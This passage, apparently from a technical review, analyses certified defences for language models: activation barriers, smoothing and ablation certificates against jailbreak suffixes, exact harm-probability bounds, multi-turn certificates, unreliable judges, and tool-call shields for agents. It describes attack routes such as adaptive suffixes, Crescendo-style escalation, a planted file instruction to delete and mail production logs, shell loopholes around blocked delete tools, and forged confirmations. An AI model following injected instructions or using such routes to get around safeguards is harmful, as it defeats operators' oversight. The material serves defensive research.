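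The inequality constrains only the initial direction of the move, and a straight line tangent to the disc leaves it immediately. With a step of length 0.01 in the same direction, B would fall to only −0.0001, and the controller could then turn. But a language model generates whole tokens, so the controller can't turn partway through one. *Barrier Steering* uses a continuous-time lemma to conclude that B after a step is at least e^(−α) times B before it, which would make B at least 0 in this example.

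BarrierSteer would notice that (1, 1) is unsafe and correct it, because it calculates the slope there and not at the previous activation. Whether the correction succeeds depends on where the model came from. With α = 0.1, the formula for the edited activation gives these results:

| Previous activation | Activation before the edit | Activation after the edit | B after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
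| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.475, 0.475) | 0.55 |
| (−0.7, −0.7) | (1, 1) | (−0.725, −0.725) | −0.05 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.975, 0.975) | −0.90 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 |

In the second row, the previous activation was safe (B was 0.02) and the edited one wasn't, so the safe set isn't forward invariant. In the last row, the model was already moving towards the safe set quickly enough to satisfy the inequality, so the method leaves an unsafe activation unchanged. Tran and colleagues say that a single edit may not reach the safe set. Even where their lemma applies, it guarantees a reduction in the violation of only about 10% per token with α = 0.1, or 1% with α = 0.01.

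The discrete-time condition avoids this problem by testing B at the point where the step ends. The software could recompute B after each edit and keep editing until B was nonnegative, or stop the answer if that failed. Either change would make the claim about B true at layer 20, but it would slow generation and might make the text less coherent.

Singh and colleagues may have encountered the same problem in a simulation of a tiny transformer with two tokens. Their filter is supposed to keep the toxicity score at least 0.1 below the permitted limit. They prove that it does so in continuous time, but the score came closer to the limit in 1.3% of 150 simulated runs, which they suspect was due to the finite time steps. It never crossed the limit in those runs. When an adversary disturbed the control input by up to 0.1, the score crossed the limit in 55% of runs with an ordinary barrier filter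 and 18% with their filter. With disturbances of up to 0.2, it did so in 78% and 65% of runs. Their filter also used about 56 times as much control effort. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

### What the edit doesn't reach

BarrierSteer edits one layer, and later layers can still turn a "safe" activation into harmful text. In Gemma-2-9B, 22 of the 42 layers come after the edit. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The edited activation may also be unlike any that the model produces by itself. The classifier would then have no similar training examples, and its score may be unreliable.

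Language models also keep a cache of what each layer computed for earlier tokens and use it for every later token. In a standard transformer, the output of layer 20 for the next token depends on that token and on what layers 1 to 20 stored for the earlier ones. An edit to layer 20's output happens after those values are stored, so it can't change them. It can affect only the higher layers and, through them, the choice of the next token. If the edit doesn't change which token the model chooses, layer 20's output for that token is also unchanged.

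The equation dh/dt = u therefore describes the edited system badly. It suits a vehicle, which starts each step from where the last one ended, but a language model doesn't start its next step from the edited activation. Small corrections don't add up from token to token as the theorem assumes, so a violation needn't shrink over a long answer. The method also edits only the answer's activations, so the attacker's prompt stays in the cache unedited.

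### What nobody has verified

To prove that a barrier holds, a verifier would have to check its inequalities at every activation that some prompt can produce. Tran and colleagues report no such check. Each of their barrier networks for Qwen2-1.5B has about 5.9 million parameters and 1,536 inputs, while full proofs for control systems already take days with six state variables. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) notes that earlier control methods for language models could not model the worst course that generation might take. It uses reachability analysis, which determines what states a system can reach, but its safety values are also learned.

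Even a faster verifier couldn't prove Condition 2, which requires B to be negative at every unsafe state, because "unsafe" has no precise definition for an activation. It means that the activation leads to a harmful answer, and the only evidence of that is a set of labels from another model. A verifier could prove other properties of b, such as a nonzero slope wherever b is negative, but it couldn't prove that b is negative for every harmful answer until someone defined harm independently of b.

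Tran and colleagues call BarrierSteer's guarantees "conditional on the learned barriers accurately capturing the intended safety properties", and they say it does not give a worst-case guarantee. They also don't claim that it is ready for production, since they tested it only on open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters.

BarrierSteer still has some value as an empirical defence. It makes Qwen2-1.5B take about 12% longer to write its answers, needs no retraining of the language model, and lets an operator add a barrier when a new kind of harm appears. The steering itself also seems to add protection. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma-2-9B only to decide when to apply a fixed edit, 12.5% or more of the nine familiar attacks succeeded, compared with none under BarrierSteer. But they didn't compare BarrierSteer with ending the answer as soon as a barrier becomes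 negative. That simpler defence would need no assumptions about dynamics, though it would turn every false alarm into a refusal.

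## Certificates for prompts and conversations

A barrier on hidden states depends on a learned classifier that nobody has checked against all the states that prompts can produce. Other research certifies the text itself and treats the language model as a program that takes a prompt and returns a randomly sampled answer. The usefulness of such a certificate against an attacker depends mostly on which prompts it covers.

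### Four claims about a text model

A language model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Let h(x) be the probability that the answer to prompt x is harmful. One could try to prove any of these claims:

| Scope | Example of a claim | Who chooses the prompt |
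|---|---|---|
| One prompt | h(x) ≤ 0.01 for this particular x | nobody, because x is fixed |
| Every nearby prompt | h(x′) ≤ 0.01 for every x′ within five edits of x | an attacker, within five edits |
| A distribution of prompts | h(x) ≤ 0.01 for at least 99% of prompts drawn from D | chance |
| A conversation | ten answers in a row are harmless with probability at least 0.9, whatever a permitted attacker writes | an attacker, one turn at a time |

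The claims about nearby prompts and conversations hold for every permitted choice, so they cover an attacker who optimizes within the limits. The claim about a distribution holds only for most prompts drawn from it. If D consists of a million equally likely prompts, 10,000 of them may always produce a harmful answer, and an attacker needs to find only one.

### Voting over damaged copies

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in 2023, adapts randomized smoothing from images to text. It defends against attacks that append a suffix of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. These suffixes tend to stop working when a few characters change, so SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and collects an answer to each copy. A judge program labels each answer as harmful or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers with the majority label.

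The original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters of its suffix have changed. The rest is counting. Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and each copy has M characters changed. One copy then defeats the attack with probability at least

α = Σ C(s, i)·C(m − s, M − i)/C(m, M), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and s.

The defence works if at least half of the copies defeat the attack, which has probability

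Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that it fails. As more characters change, the attacks' success rate falls roughly exponentially but levels off above zero. For suffixes found by gradient search against Llama 2, the fitted success rate after k random changes is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes, which multiplies α by 1 − ε.

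In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and each copy has 24 characters changed. According to the fitted curve, an operator who accepts ε = 0.05 needs k = 6. At least 6 of the 24 changes land in the suffix with probability 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.93. Ten copies then stop the attack more than 99.99% of the time, and three copies stop it 98.6% of the time.

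These figures are too optimistic, because the fitted 5% is an average over many attacks. Suppose 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and the other 5% always survive. The average is still 5%, but voting never stops the suffixes that survive, however many copies the defence makes. An attacker would use only those suffixes.

An attack's fragility also depends on the text the attacker chooses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt the suffix to the defence. An attacker who does adapt could apply random changes during the search and keep the suffixes that still work. Attacks written in ordinary language are already harder to disrupt and need a larger k for the same ε.

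### Hiding tokens

Random ablation avoids assumptions about the attack. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the model only k randomly chosen tokens from the N in a user's message, along with the fixed system prompt. The model then decides whether to refuse. The defence repeats this for many random selections and follows the majority decision.

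If an attacker replaces r tokens, a selection contains none of them with probability

ρ = C(N − r, k)/C(N, k).

In those selections, the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attacker can influence only the remaining share, 1 − ρ. So the majority label's share p₁ can fall by at most 1 − ρ, and the other label's share p₂ can rise by at most the same amount. The majority can't change if

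p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − ρ).

This covers every replacement of r tokens, no matter how the attacker found it. The shares are estimates from samples, but the defender draws those samples, as in randomized smoothing for images.

However, the theorem and algorithm in the paper use the condition p₁ − p₂ > 1 − 2ρ, although the proof gives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ). The published threshold is therefore too low by 1. If the model receives 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token has a 70% chance of being visible, so ρ is 0.3 and the correct threshold is 1.4. Because p₁ and p₂ are shares, their difference can't exceed 1, so this setting can't certify even one replacement. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for this setting against gradient-based attacks. Even their mistaken condition allows a radius of at most 7 with the 100,000 samples they used.

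The correct condition holds only if more than half of the selections miss the attacker's tokens. The table shows the largest radius this allows in a long message, even if every selection gives the same label. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius under the correct condition | Exam score |
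|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Certifying against six replaced tokens therefore halves the exam score, and a 100-character suffix contains far more than six tokens. The proof also compares messages position by position, so if an attacker inserts one token at the start, every later token moves and nearly every position counts as changed.

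The defence may still work well in practice. With 70% of tokens visible, it cut the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this was a test against one attack, and the corrected theorem adds no guarantee to the result.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the correct condition and reports much smaller radii, averaging from 1.2 words for mathematics problems to 3.5 for news articles. The method replaces hidden words with similar ones instead of leaving gaps, and multiplies the threshold by a factor γ between 0 and 1 to account for how little these replacements disturb the prediction. A γ below 1 is an assumption about the model, and an attacker can try to violate it. The proof also requires each replacement to depend only on the visible words, but a synonym depends on the hidden word.

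Another limitation is that the radius applies only after a language model has cut the input down to its most important words. An attacker edits the full input, and one edit there might change which words remain.

### What rewording does to the guarantee

Edit distance counts changed words, regardless of their meaning. "How do I open a lock without its key?" and "What gets me through a door when someone else has the key?" are requests for much the same help, but they share almost no words in the same position. A certificate with a radius of three word changes around the first question doesn't cover the second.

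A larger radius can't solve this. The first question has nine words, so a radius of nine would cover every nine-word prompt, including harmless ones. A classifier could have such a certificate only if it gave all these prompts the same label.

Small edits can also change the right answer. "How do I get into my account?" and "How do I get into her account?" differ by one word, yet a certificate of radius one around either question guarantees that the classifier treats them alike. The guarantee is useful against typing errors and small character changes, but like a certificate for an image, it doesn't stop an attacker who can go beyond the radius.

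### Exact bounds for one prompt

With a fixed prompt, the only uncertainty is in the model's random choices, and the model computes their probabilities itself. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use those probabilities to bound the chance that an answer passes a given check. The check can be any deterministic program that reads the finished answer. Their verifier searches a tree of possible answers:

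1. It starts with the empty answer, which has probability 1, and the bounds 0 and 1.
2. It takes the most probable text that it hasn't yet settled.
3. If that text is unfinished, it runs the model once and adds every possible next token as a new branch.
4. If the text is finished, it runs the check. A pass adds the text's probability to the lower bound, and a failure subtracts it from the upper bound.
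5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every unsettled text has a probability of at most ε, or until it has used up its budget.

Suppose that, among the finished answers found so far, those that pass have a total probability of 0.6 and those that fail have a total of 0.25. The true chance of a pass is then between 0.6 and 0.75, since the remaining 0.15 could pass or fail. These bounds don't require a confidence level, because the verifier adds up exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

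Expanding the most probable text first is also the fastest order. A text can't become more probable as it gets longer, so any method that settles every text with probability above ε must expand every unfinished text above ε, and BEAVER expands only those.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, with 300 prompts for each task. They call a prompt safe if the chance of a pass is provably at least 90%, and risky if it is provably lower. The results for toxic language were:

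| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |

A comparison method that sampled whole answers and added up their probabilities also gave sound bounds, but BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on this task with less than a quarter as many model runs. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

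A prompt counted as "safe" here can still produce a failure in one answer out of ten. An attacker who repeats such a prompt ten times has up to a 65% chance of getting at least one failure.

The method works only for short answers, which in these tests had at most 32 tokens. If each token in an answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens and about 10⁻²³ at 500. With long answers, nearly all the probability is therefore spread over texts whose individual probabilities are far below any practical ε, and the bounds stay close to 0 and 1. The bounds also apply only to the tested weights at temperature 1, the setting that uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

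The same method can test whether a model's answer follows its reasoning. For each of 10 insecure-code prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts from each of two reasoning models and bounded the risk of the answer that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, and someone reading only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

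### From one prompt to a distribution

The 300 prompts for each task were random draws from a distribution that combines ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts, so counting the risky ones gives a statistical certificate for the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email-address distribution are risky for each of the five models. For toxic language, the lower bound is at least 83% for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama, 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

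These results prove that a danger exists, so they remain useful against an attacker. If 42% of prompts are risky, an attacker can find one by drawing a few at random. A proof that 99% of randomly drawn prompts are safe would be much less useful against an attacker.

### Harmful answers too rare to sample

Sampling gives little information about answers that occur once in a million attempts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree but gives priority to the branches that look most harmful. The method averages the model's hidden states over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. It gives higher priority to branches whose hidden states point in that direction, and also to more probable branches.

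The search adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, which gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. A poor choice of direction makes the search less productive but can't make the bound wrong, just as an untrusted learner's mistakes only waste time.

For one dangerous request to a small Llama model, ordinary sampling with a budget of about 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers. At temperature 1, this result showed, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of a harmful answer was at most 5.2%. With the same budget, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, so an attacker who kept repeating the request would need at most about 2.4 million attempts on average. At temperature 0.2, which favours the most probable tokens, the proven lower bound was only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

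The method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because it gives no upper bound on the probability of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with BEAVER at equal budgets and found that it proved fewer prompts risky. Its advantage is that it can search directly for rare harms, which BEAVER reaches only after settling everything more probable.

### A worst case over a whole conversation

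An attacker in a conversation can read each answer before writing the next message. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define a guarantee for this case. They describe the conversation after turn t by a state sₜ, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text so far. At each turn the attacker sees the state and chooses a message within a fixed edit distance of a reference message. The language model then answers at random. The certified robustness over k turns is

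ρₖ = the lowest value, over all permitted attackers, of P(s₁, …, sₖ are all safe).

To bound ρₖ, let p be the lowest probability that the conversation stays safe for one more turn, over every safe state and every permitted message. At each turn, at least a fraction p of the conversations that have been safe so far remain safe, so ρₖ ≥ pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. If the bound must stay above 0.9, the conversation can last at most two turns.

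Liu and colleagues show that pᵏ is exact for some systems, such as one in which each turn is an independent draw. A better bound therefore needs an extra assumption about the system, and they propose one called safety persistence. A state's margin is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. Safety persistence requires that, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. It follows that ρₖ ≥ βᵏ.

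β can never be greater than p, so the case in which they present this as an improvement can't occur. If the next state is safe and keeps enough margin with probability at least β, then it is safe with probability at least β. This holds for every safe state and every permitted attacker, so p is at least β. In the experiments, the estimates for LLaMA-2-7B were β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, so the apparent gain must come from estimation error.

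They also group the states into "modes", which are clusters of similar conversations. In their example, each turn within a mode is safe with probability 0.98, each change of mode is safe with probability 0.7, and a conversation of 20 turns has three changes. The bound is then 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24. If every turn could be as dangerous as a change of mode, the bound would be 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008.

The grouping therefore helps if something limits the number of mode changes to three. But an attacker can change the subject at will, and the general theorem assumes the worst route through the modes. If a route can change mode at every turn, the bound returns to 0.0008.

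### What the conversation experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 with 150 harmful requests. The certificate lets the attacker change up to five characters of each message. They simulated one attack that makes random edits within this limit and another that escalates over several turns, from a harmless question to the harmful request. The results after ten turns were:

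| Model | pᵏ | Reported bound | Safe under random edits | Safe under escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.32 | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.28 | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 60% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 56% | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 49% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 40% | 30% |

The reported bound combines modes with persistence. Under the paper's formula, this combined bound equals the mode bound multiplied by β once for each change of mode, so it can't be higher than the mode bound. But for LLaMA-2-7B over five turns, the paper reports a combined bound of 0.36 and a mode bound of 0.34.

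Liu and colleagues take the gap between the bounds and the observed safety as confirmation that attackers didn't violate the bounds, but the confirmation is weak. A lower bound on safety under the worst attack should be below the safety observed under any particular attack, and random edits are far from the worst attack. Other defences that passed fixed tests have failed once attackers adapted to them. A model may also behave better when its input resembles a test than in real use, which weakens any inference from such experiments.

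Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the escalating attack is outside the certified set, because its messages introduce new topics instead of changing a few characters. Their version follows fixed templates, which makes it weaker than Crescendo, the attack it imitates, where another language model adapts each message to the previous answer. According to their introduction, Crescendo succeeds almost every time against production models in fewer than ten turns. The probability of safety against it is then near zero, below the ten-turn bounds in the table, so these bounds can't be read as limits on such an attack.

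Even for small edits, the experiments don't establish a worst case. The persistence condition must hold for every safe state and every permitted attacker, but the experiments estimate β from 100 sampled state-message pairs in each mode. They use the lower end of a confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for an attacker who picks the worst pair. The certificates against data poisoning have the same gap.

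The modes come from 500 ordinary, safe conversations, so an attacker may also lead the model into states that no mode covers. The method sets each cluster's radius at the 90th percentile of distances from its centre, so about a tenth of even those 500 conversations fall outside their own cluster.

A sample of 100 is too small for long conversations even without an attacker. If all 100 samples are safe, then by the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, the per-turn probability of safety is at least 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.970 with 95% confidence. Over 20 turns, this lower bound falls to 0.970²⁰ ≈ 0.55. A bound of 0.9 over 20 turns requires 569 samples, all safe, and would still apply only to messages drawn in the same way.

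### The judge is part of the specification

All of these certificates need a rule for deciding which answers are harmful. Liu and colleagues treat an answer as safe if it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", and as unsafe if it contains a listed keyword without such a phrase. An answer that refuses in its first sentence and then complies would therefore count as safe. When they used a neural classifier instead, the five-turn bound for LLaMA-2-7B fell from 0.36 to 0.33, while the observed safety under escalation rose from 55% to 59%.

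Suppose a proof limits how often a judge flags the answers to a prompt. The probability of real harm then satisfies

P(harm) ≤ P(judge flags the answer) + P(harm that the judge misses).

The proof covers only the first term. If the judge flags at most 5% of answers and catches half of the harmful ones, up to 10% of answers may be harmful. If an attacker finds prompts whose harmful answers the judge always misses, the first term can be zero even when every answer is harmful.

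*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well automated judges recognize harmful answers from attacked models. It collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under five attacks. A judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing.

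Combining judges didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. They may have the same weaknesses, just as verifiers that share code can have the same bug.

The audit probably understates how well judges classify ordinary answers, because it includes only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Most answers to harmful requests are plain refusals, which are much easier to classify. The audit also barely measures how often judges miss harm, because harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed never reached the human labellers. Missed harm is the most important error for a certificate because it can make the claim of safety false, whereas a false alarm only makes the proved bound too pessimistic.

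Wadhwa and colleagues point out that benchmarks and attack tests rely on the same judges, so unreliable judges undermine those results too. This is a fair defence of their method, but the certificate still covers the judge's labels rather than actual harm.

The problem is smaller for narrow harms, as with a DNA synthesizer's list of banned sequences. BEAVER's email-address check looks for 3,294 known addresses, which a program can do without error.

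## Certificates for agents that call tools

A program can recognize a banned DNA sequence, and many of the harms an agent might cause, without a judge. An agent is a language model that calls tools to do things such as read a file, send an email or make a payment, and uses each result to choose the next call. Deleting a production database, for example, is a definite event, so software between the model and its tools can block it. Certificates for prompts bound what a model writes, but a certificate for an agent can instead cover the interface to the tools and treat the model as an arbitrary controller that may be hostile.

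In the vehicle example, the controller was fixed and the attacker chose the pushes. Here the attacker may choose every action, and safety depends on which actions the software permits and how the tools respond. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Even if that instruction takes over the model completely, the certificate still applies, because it already allows for an attacker who chooses every action.

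### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

A language model's next call can depend on the whole transcript so far, which has no fixed size. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with a short list of true-or-false statements called predicates. Its main test uses a small file system with four predicates: whether the agent is in the protected production directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for its change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. The actions are read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and halt (which hands the task to a person).

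A shield is a table that lists the permitted actions for each combination of facts. Halting is always permitted. If the model proposes a forbidden call, the software blocks it and either prompts the model again or halts.

The certificate bounds the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within T calls. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the worst-case risk with k calls left is

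Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·Vₖ₋₁(s′).

Unsafe states always have the value 1, and the halted state always has the value 0. Every other state has the value 0 when no calls are left. The maximum covers every controller that takes only actions the shield permits, because a controller that remembers the transcript or acts at random can't do more harm than one that takes the worst permitted action at each step. A company can therefore replace the model without recomputing the certificate.

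Nobody knows P exactly, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs. For each pair of state and action, they count the outcomes of the first n logged uses. They fix n before looking at the logs, since otherwise the sample size could depend on the outcomes. An engineer also has to list every outcome that each pair can have. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probabilities for all pairs then lie within a distance β of the estimates:

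β = √((2/n)·ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where k is the number of possible outcomes and R is the number of pairs with more than one. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Shifting probability from one outcome to another counts twice, so at most β/2 can move from the safest outcome to the most dangerous. The calculation assumes that it does.

If a pair has too few logged uses, the calculation uses the worst listed outcome, so the shield can block a dangerous call that nobody has tried. Engineers can choose the shield after seeing the logs, because the confidence statement is about the tools and holds for every shield at once.

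### What a thousand clean logs certify

Suppose each call has two possible outcomes, safe and harmful. There are 50 state-action pairs, and each has 1,000 logged uses without a failure. At 95% confidence,

β = √(0.002 × ln(2 × 50/0.05)) = √(0.002 × 7.60) ≈ 0.123.

Half of this is 0.062, so a risk of about 6% per call is consistent with the logs. Under the recursion, that risk grows to 12% over two calls and 72% over twenty. Certifying a risk of 0.1% per call requires a β of 0.002, which takes about 3.8 million logged uses of each pair.

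Many of these samples are needed only because the inequality is general-purpose and makes no special use of a record without failures. The earlier bound for n samples without a failure does use such a record, and if we divide the 5% error equally among the 50 pairs, it limits the failure rate of each pair to about 0.7%. The bound for twenty calls falls to 13%, and certifying 0.1% per call takes about 6,900 uses of each pair without a failure. This is much more practical, but a single logged failure would require a different calculation.

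### No unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a 7 × 7 grid with known probabilities, where the agent has to avoid a block of unsafe cells. One shield had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. In 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. But the shield was restrictive, forbidding 50.5% of the available state-action pairs. It could have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged samples instead of just the first n.

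In the file system, the task is to change a production file after getting confirmation. The agent can cause harm by two routes. It can change permissions in production without confirmation and then write or delete, or it can delete something elsewhere and then send. The logs came from a competent scripted agent that never took either route. A shield that used the estimated probabilities directly assigned these unseen routes zero risk, and an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The robust shield stopped the same adversary while forbidding 4.2% of the state-action pairs. A simple rule against rarely seen actions was also safe, but it forbade 80.2%.

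The same robust shield then ran with the scripted agent and with three Qwen2.5 language models, each at two temperature settings. This gave seven controllers with 150 episodes each. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file that the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The results for the scripted agent and the three models at temperature 0 were:

| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Task success, no shield | Task success, shield |
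|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended unsafely. Without a shield, the injected instruction worked on the 7B model in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield stopped it by blocking one delete call in each. The 3B model did better with the shield because, after the shield blocked a chmod call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

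None of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, so by the 3/n rule the average unsafe rate is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence, but only for these controllers and this attack. The theorem covers far more controllers if its assumptions hold, and Baheri and Wei could ensure that they did because they built the sandbox.

The certified risk in the sandbox was 0.00, which statistics alone can't explain. With 4,000 counted uses, each use of a permitted call with harm on its outcome list would add about 3% to the bound. The zero must therefore come mainly from the engineers' lists of possible outcomes, which leave no short route to harm once the shield forbids about four state-action pairs.

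### When the attacker controls the tool results

The theorem allows for an attacker who controls the model completely. But someone who writes the web pages or emails that an agent reads also controls part of the environment, and the theorem's assumptions about the environment give weaker protection.

The first assumption is that the next state depends only on the predicates and the chosen action (the Markov property). An attacker can break this assumption with a server that behaves normally until the agent has opened a password file, if no predicate records that the file was opened. An attacker may also forge a predicate. If the software marks a change as confirmed based on the contents of a file, an attacker who can edit that file can supply the confirmation, and the resulting write will count as safe under the certificate.

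Baheri and Wei test the Markov property on logs. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test found a problem in four of the seven pairs it could check. But they note that passing the test doesn't prove the property, and an attacker can behave normally while the logs accumulate. They also prove that if hidden history can change the outcome probabilities by up to a distance η, the risk bound rises by at most Tη/2. With T = 20 and η = 0.1, this increase is 1, which makes the bound useless even though the attacker can shift only 5% of the probability at each call.

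The certificate also requires a complete list of outcomes for each action. Suppose the list for writing outside production contains only harmless outcomes. An attacker who can create files could put a link outside production that points into it. A write through that link would change production, which is not a listed outcome. More logs don't help, because the calculation gives unlisted outcomes a probability of zero.

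Broad tools make complete lists especially difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files and attributes 77 of them to shell loopholes, such as an agent running "rm" after the software had blocked its built-in delete tool. In another 52, filters checked the text of a command but missed its effect on the files. If a shield's action list has a single entry for "run a shell command", that entry can have almost any outcome, so the shield has to forbid it or accept a very high risk.

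Finally, the response to a call must not depend on which model made it. A file system usually satisfies this, but an attacker's website can recognize a particular agent and send it a different page. Baheri and Wei explicitly exclude environments that adapt in this way.

For calls that an attacker can influence, it is safer to ignore the logged frequencies and always assume the worst listed outcome. The recursion still works, and it then covers an attacker who adapts to the agent and the history. The sandbox shield's zero would probably still hold, since it already depends on the outcome lists. In other settings, the shield would have to forbid many more calls.

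### Which rules a gate can enforce exactly

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies any such gate could enforce, using an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. The assistant has three rules:

1. Never email personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day.
3. Send nothing after the user revokes access.

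Exact enforcement means that a gate blocks every violation of a rule and never interferes with a compliant sequence of actions. Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation happens at a definite moment and the gate's memory and checks are enough to recognize that moment. The payment rule meets both conditions. If the daily limit is 500 euros and a recipient has already received 450, the gate permits a transfer of 50 and blocks one of 51. To enforce the revocation rule, the gate needs to remember only one fact.

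No gate can exactly enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation.

A rule can also be insufficient even when it is enforced exactly. An attacker with 100 accounts can receive 500 euros in each without breaking the payment rule. If a rule language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever forbid anything. Ray shows that this question is decidable for a restricted language that can still express daily limits and revocation.

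### Calibrating a judge

The email rule is harder because someone has to decide whether a message contains personal information. A trained judge can score each message, and the gate can block messages that score above a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from examples of known violations.

Suppose we have n violating messages and set the threshold at the lowest of their scores, so that the gate blocks all n. If the next violating message comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The gate misses it only if it has the lowest score, which has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). More generally, if we set the threshold so that the gate misses m of the n examples, the bound is (m + 1)/(n + 1). The bound requires no assumption about how good the judge is, although a bad judge will also block many harmless messages.

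Limiting the risk over a whole task requires many violating examples. To keep the risk of any violation below 5% over 20 calls, Ray's simplest method divides the 5% by 20, which leaves 0.25% per call. With n violating examples, the lowest per-call limit the method can guarantee without blocking everything is 1/(n + 1), so it needs at least 399 examples to reach 0.25%.

Ray's tests show the same effect. They used 132 short instructions, 35 of them violations, from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. Half of the violations (17 or 18) set the threshold, and the rest tested it. With that few, the lowest target the gate could meet without blocking everything was 1/18 or 1/19, just over 5%. A target of 5% therefore made it block everything, whichever of the 23 judges it used. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

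### Why benign calibration fails under attack

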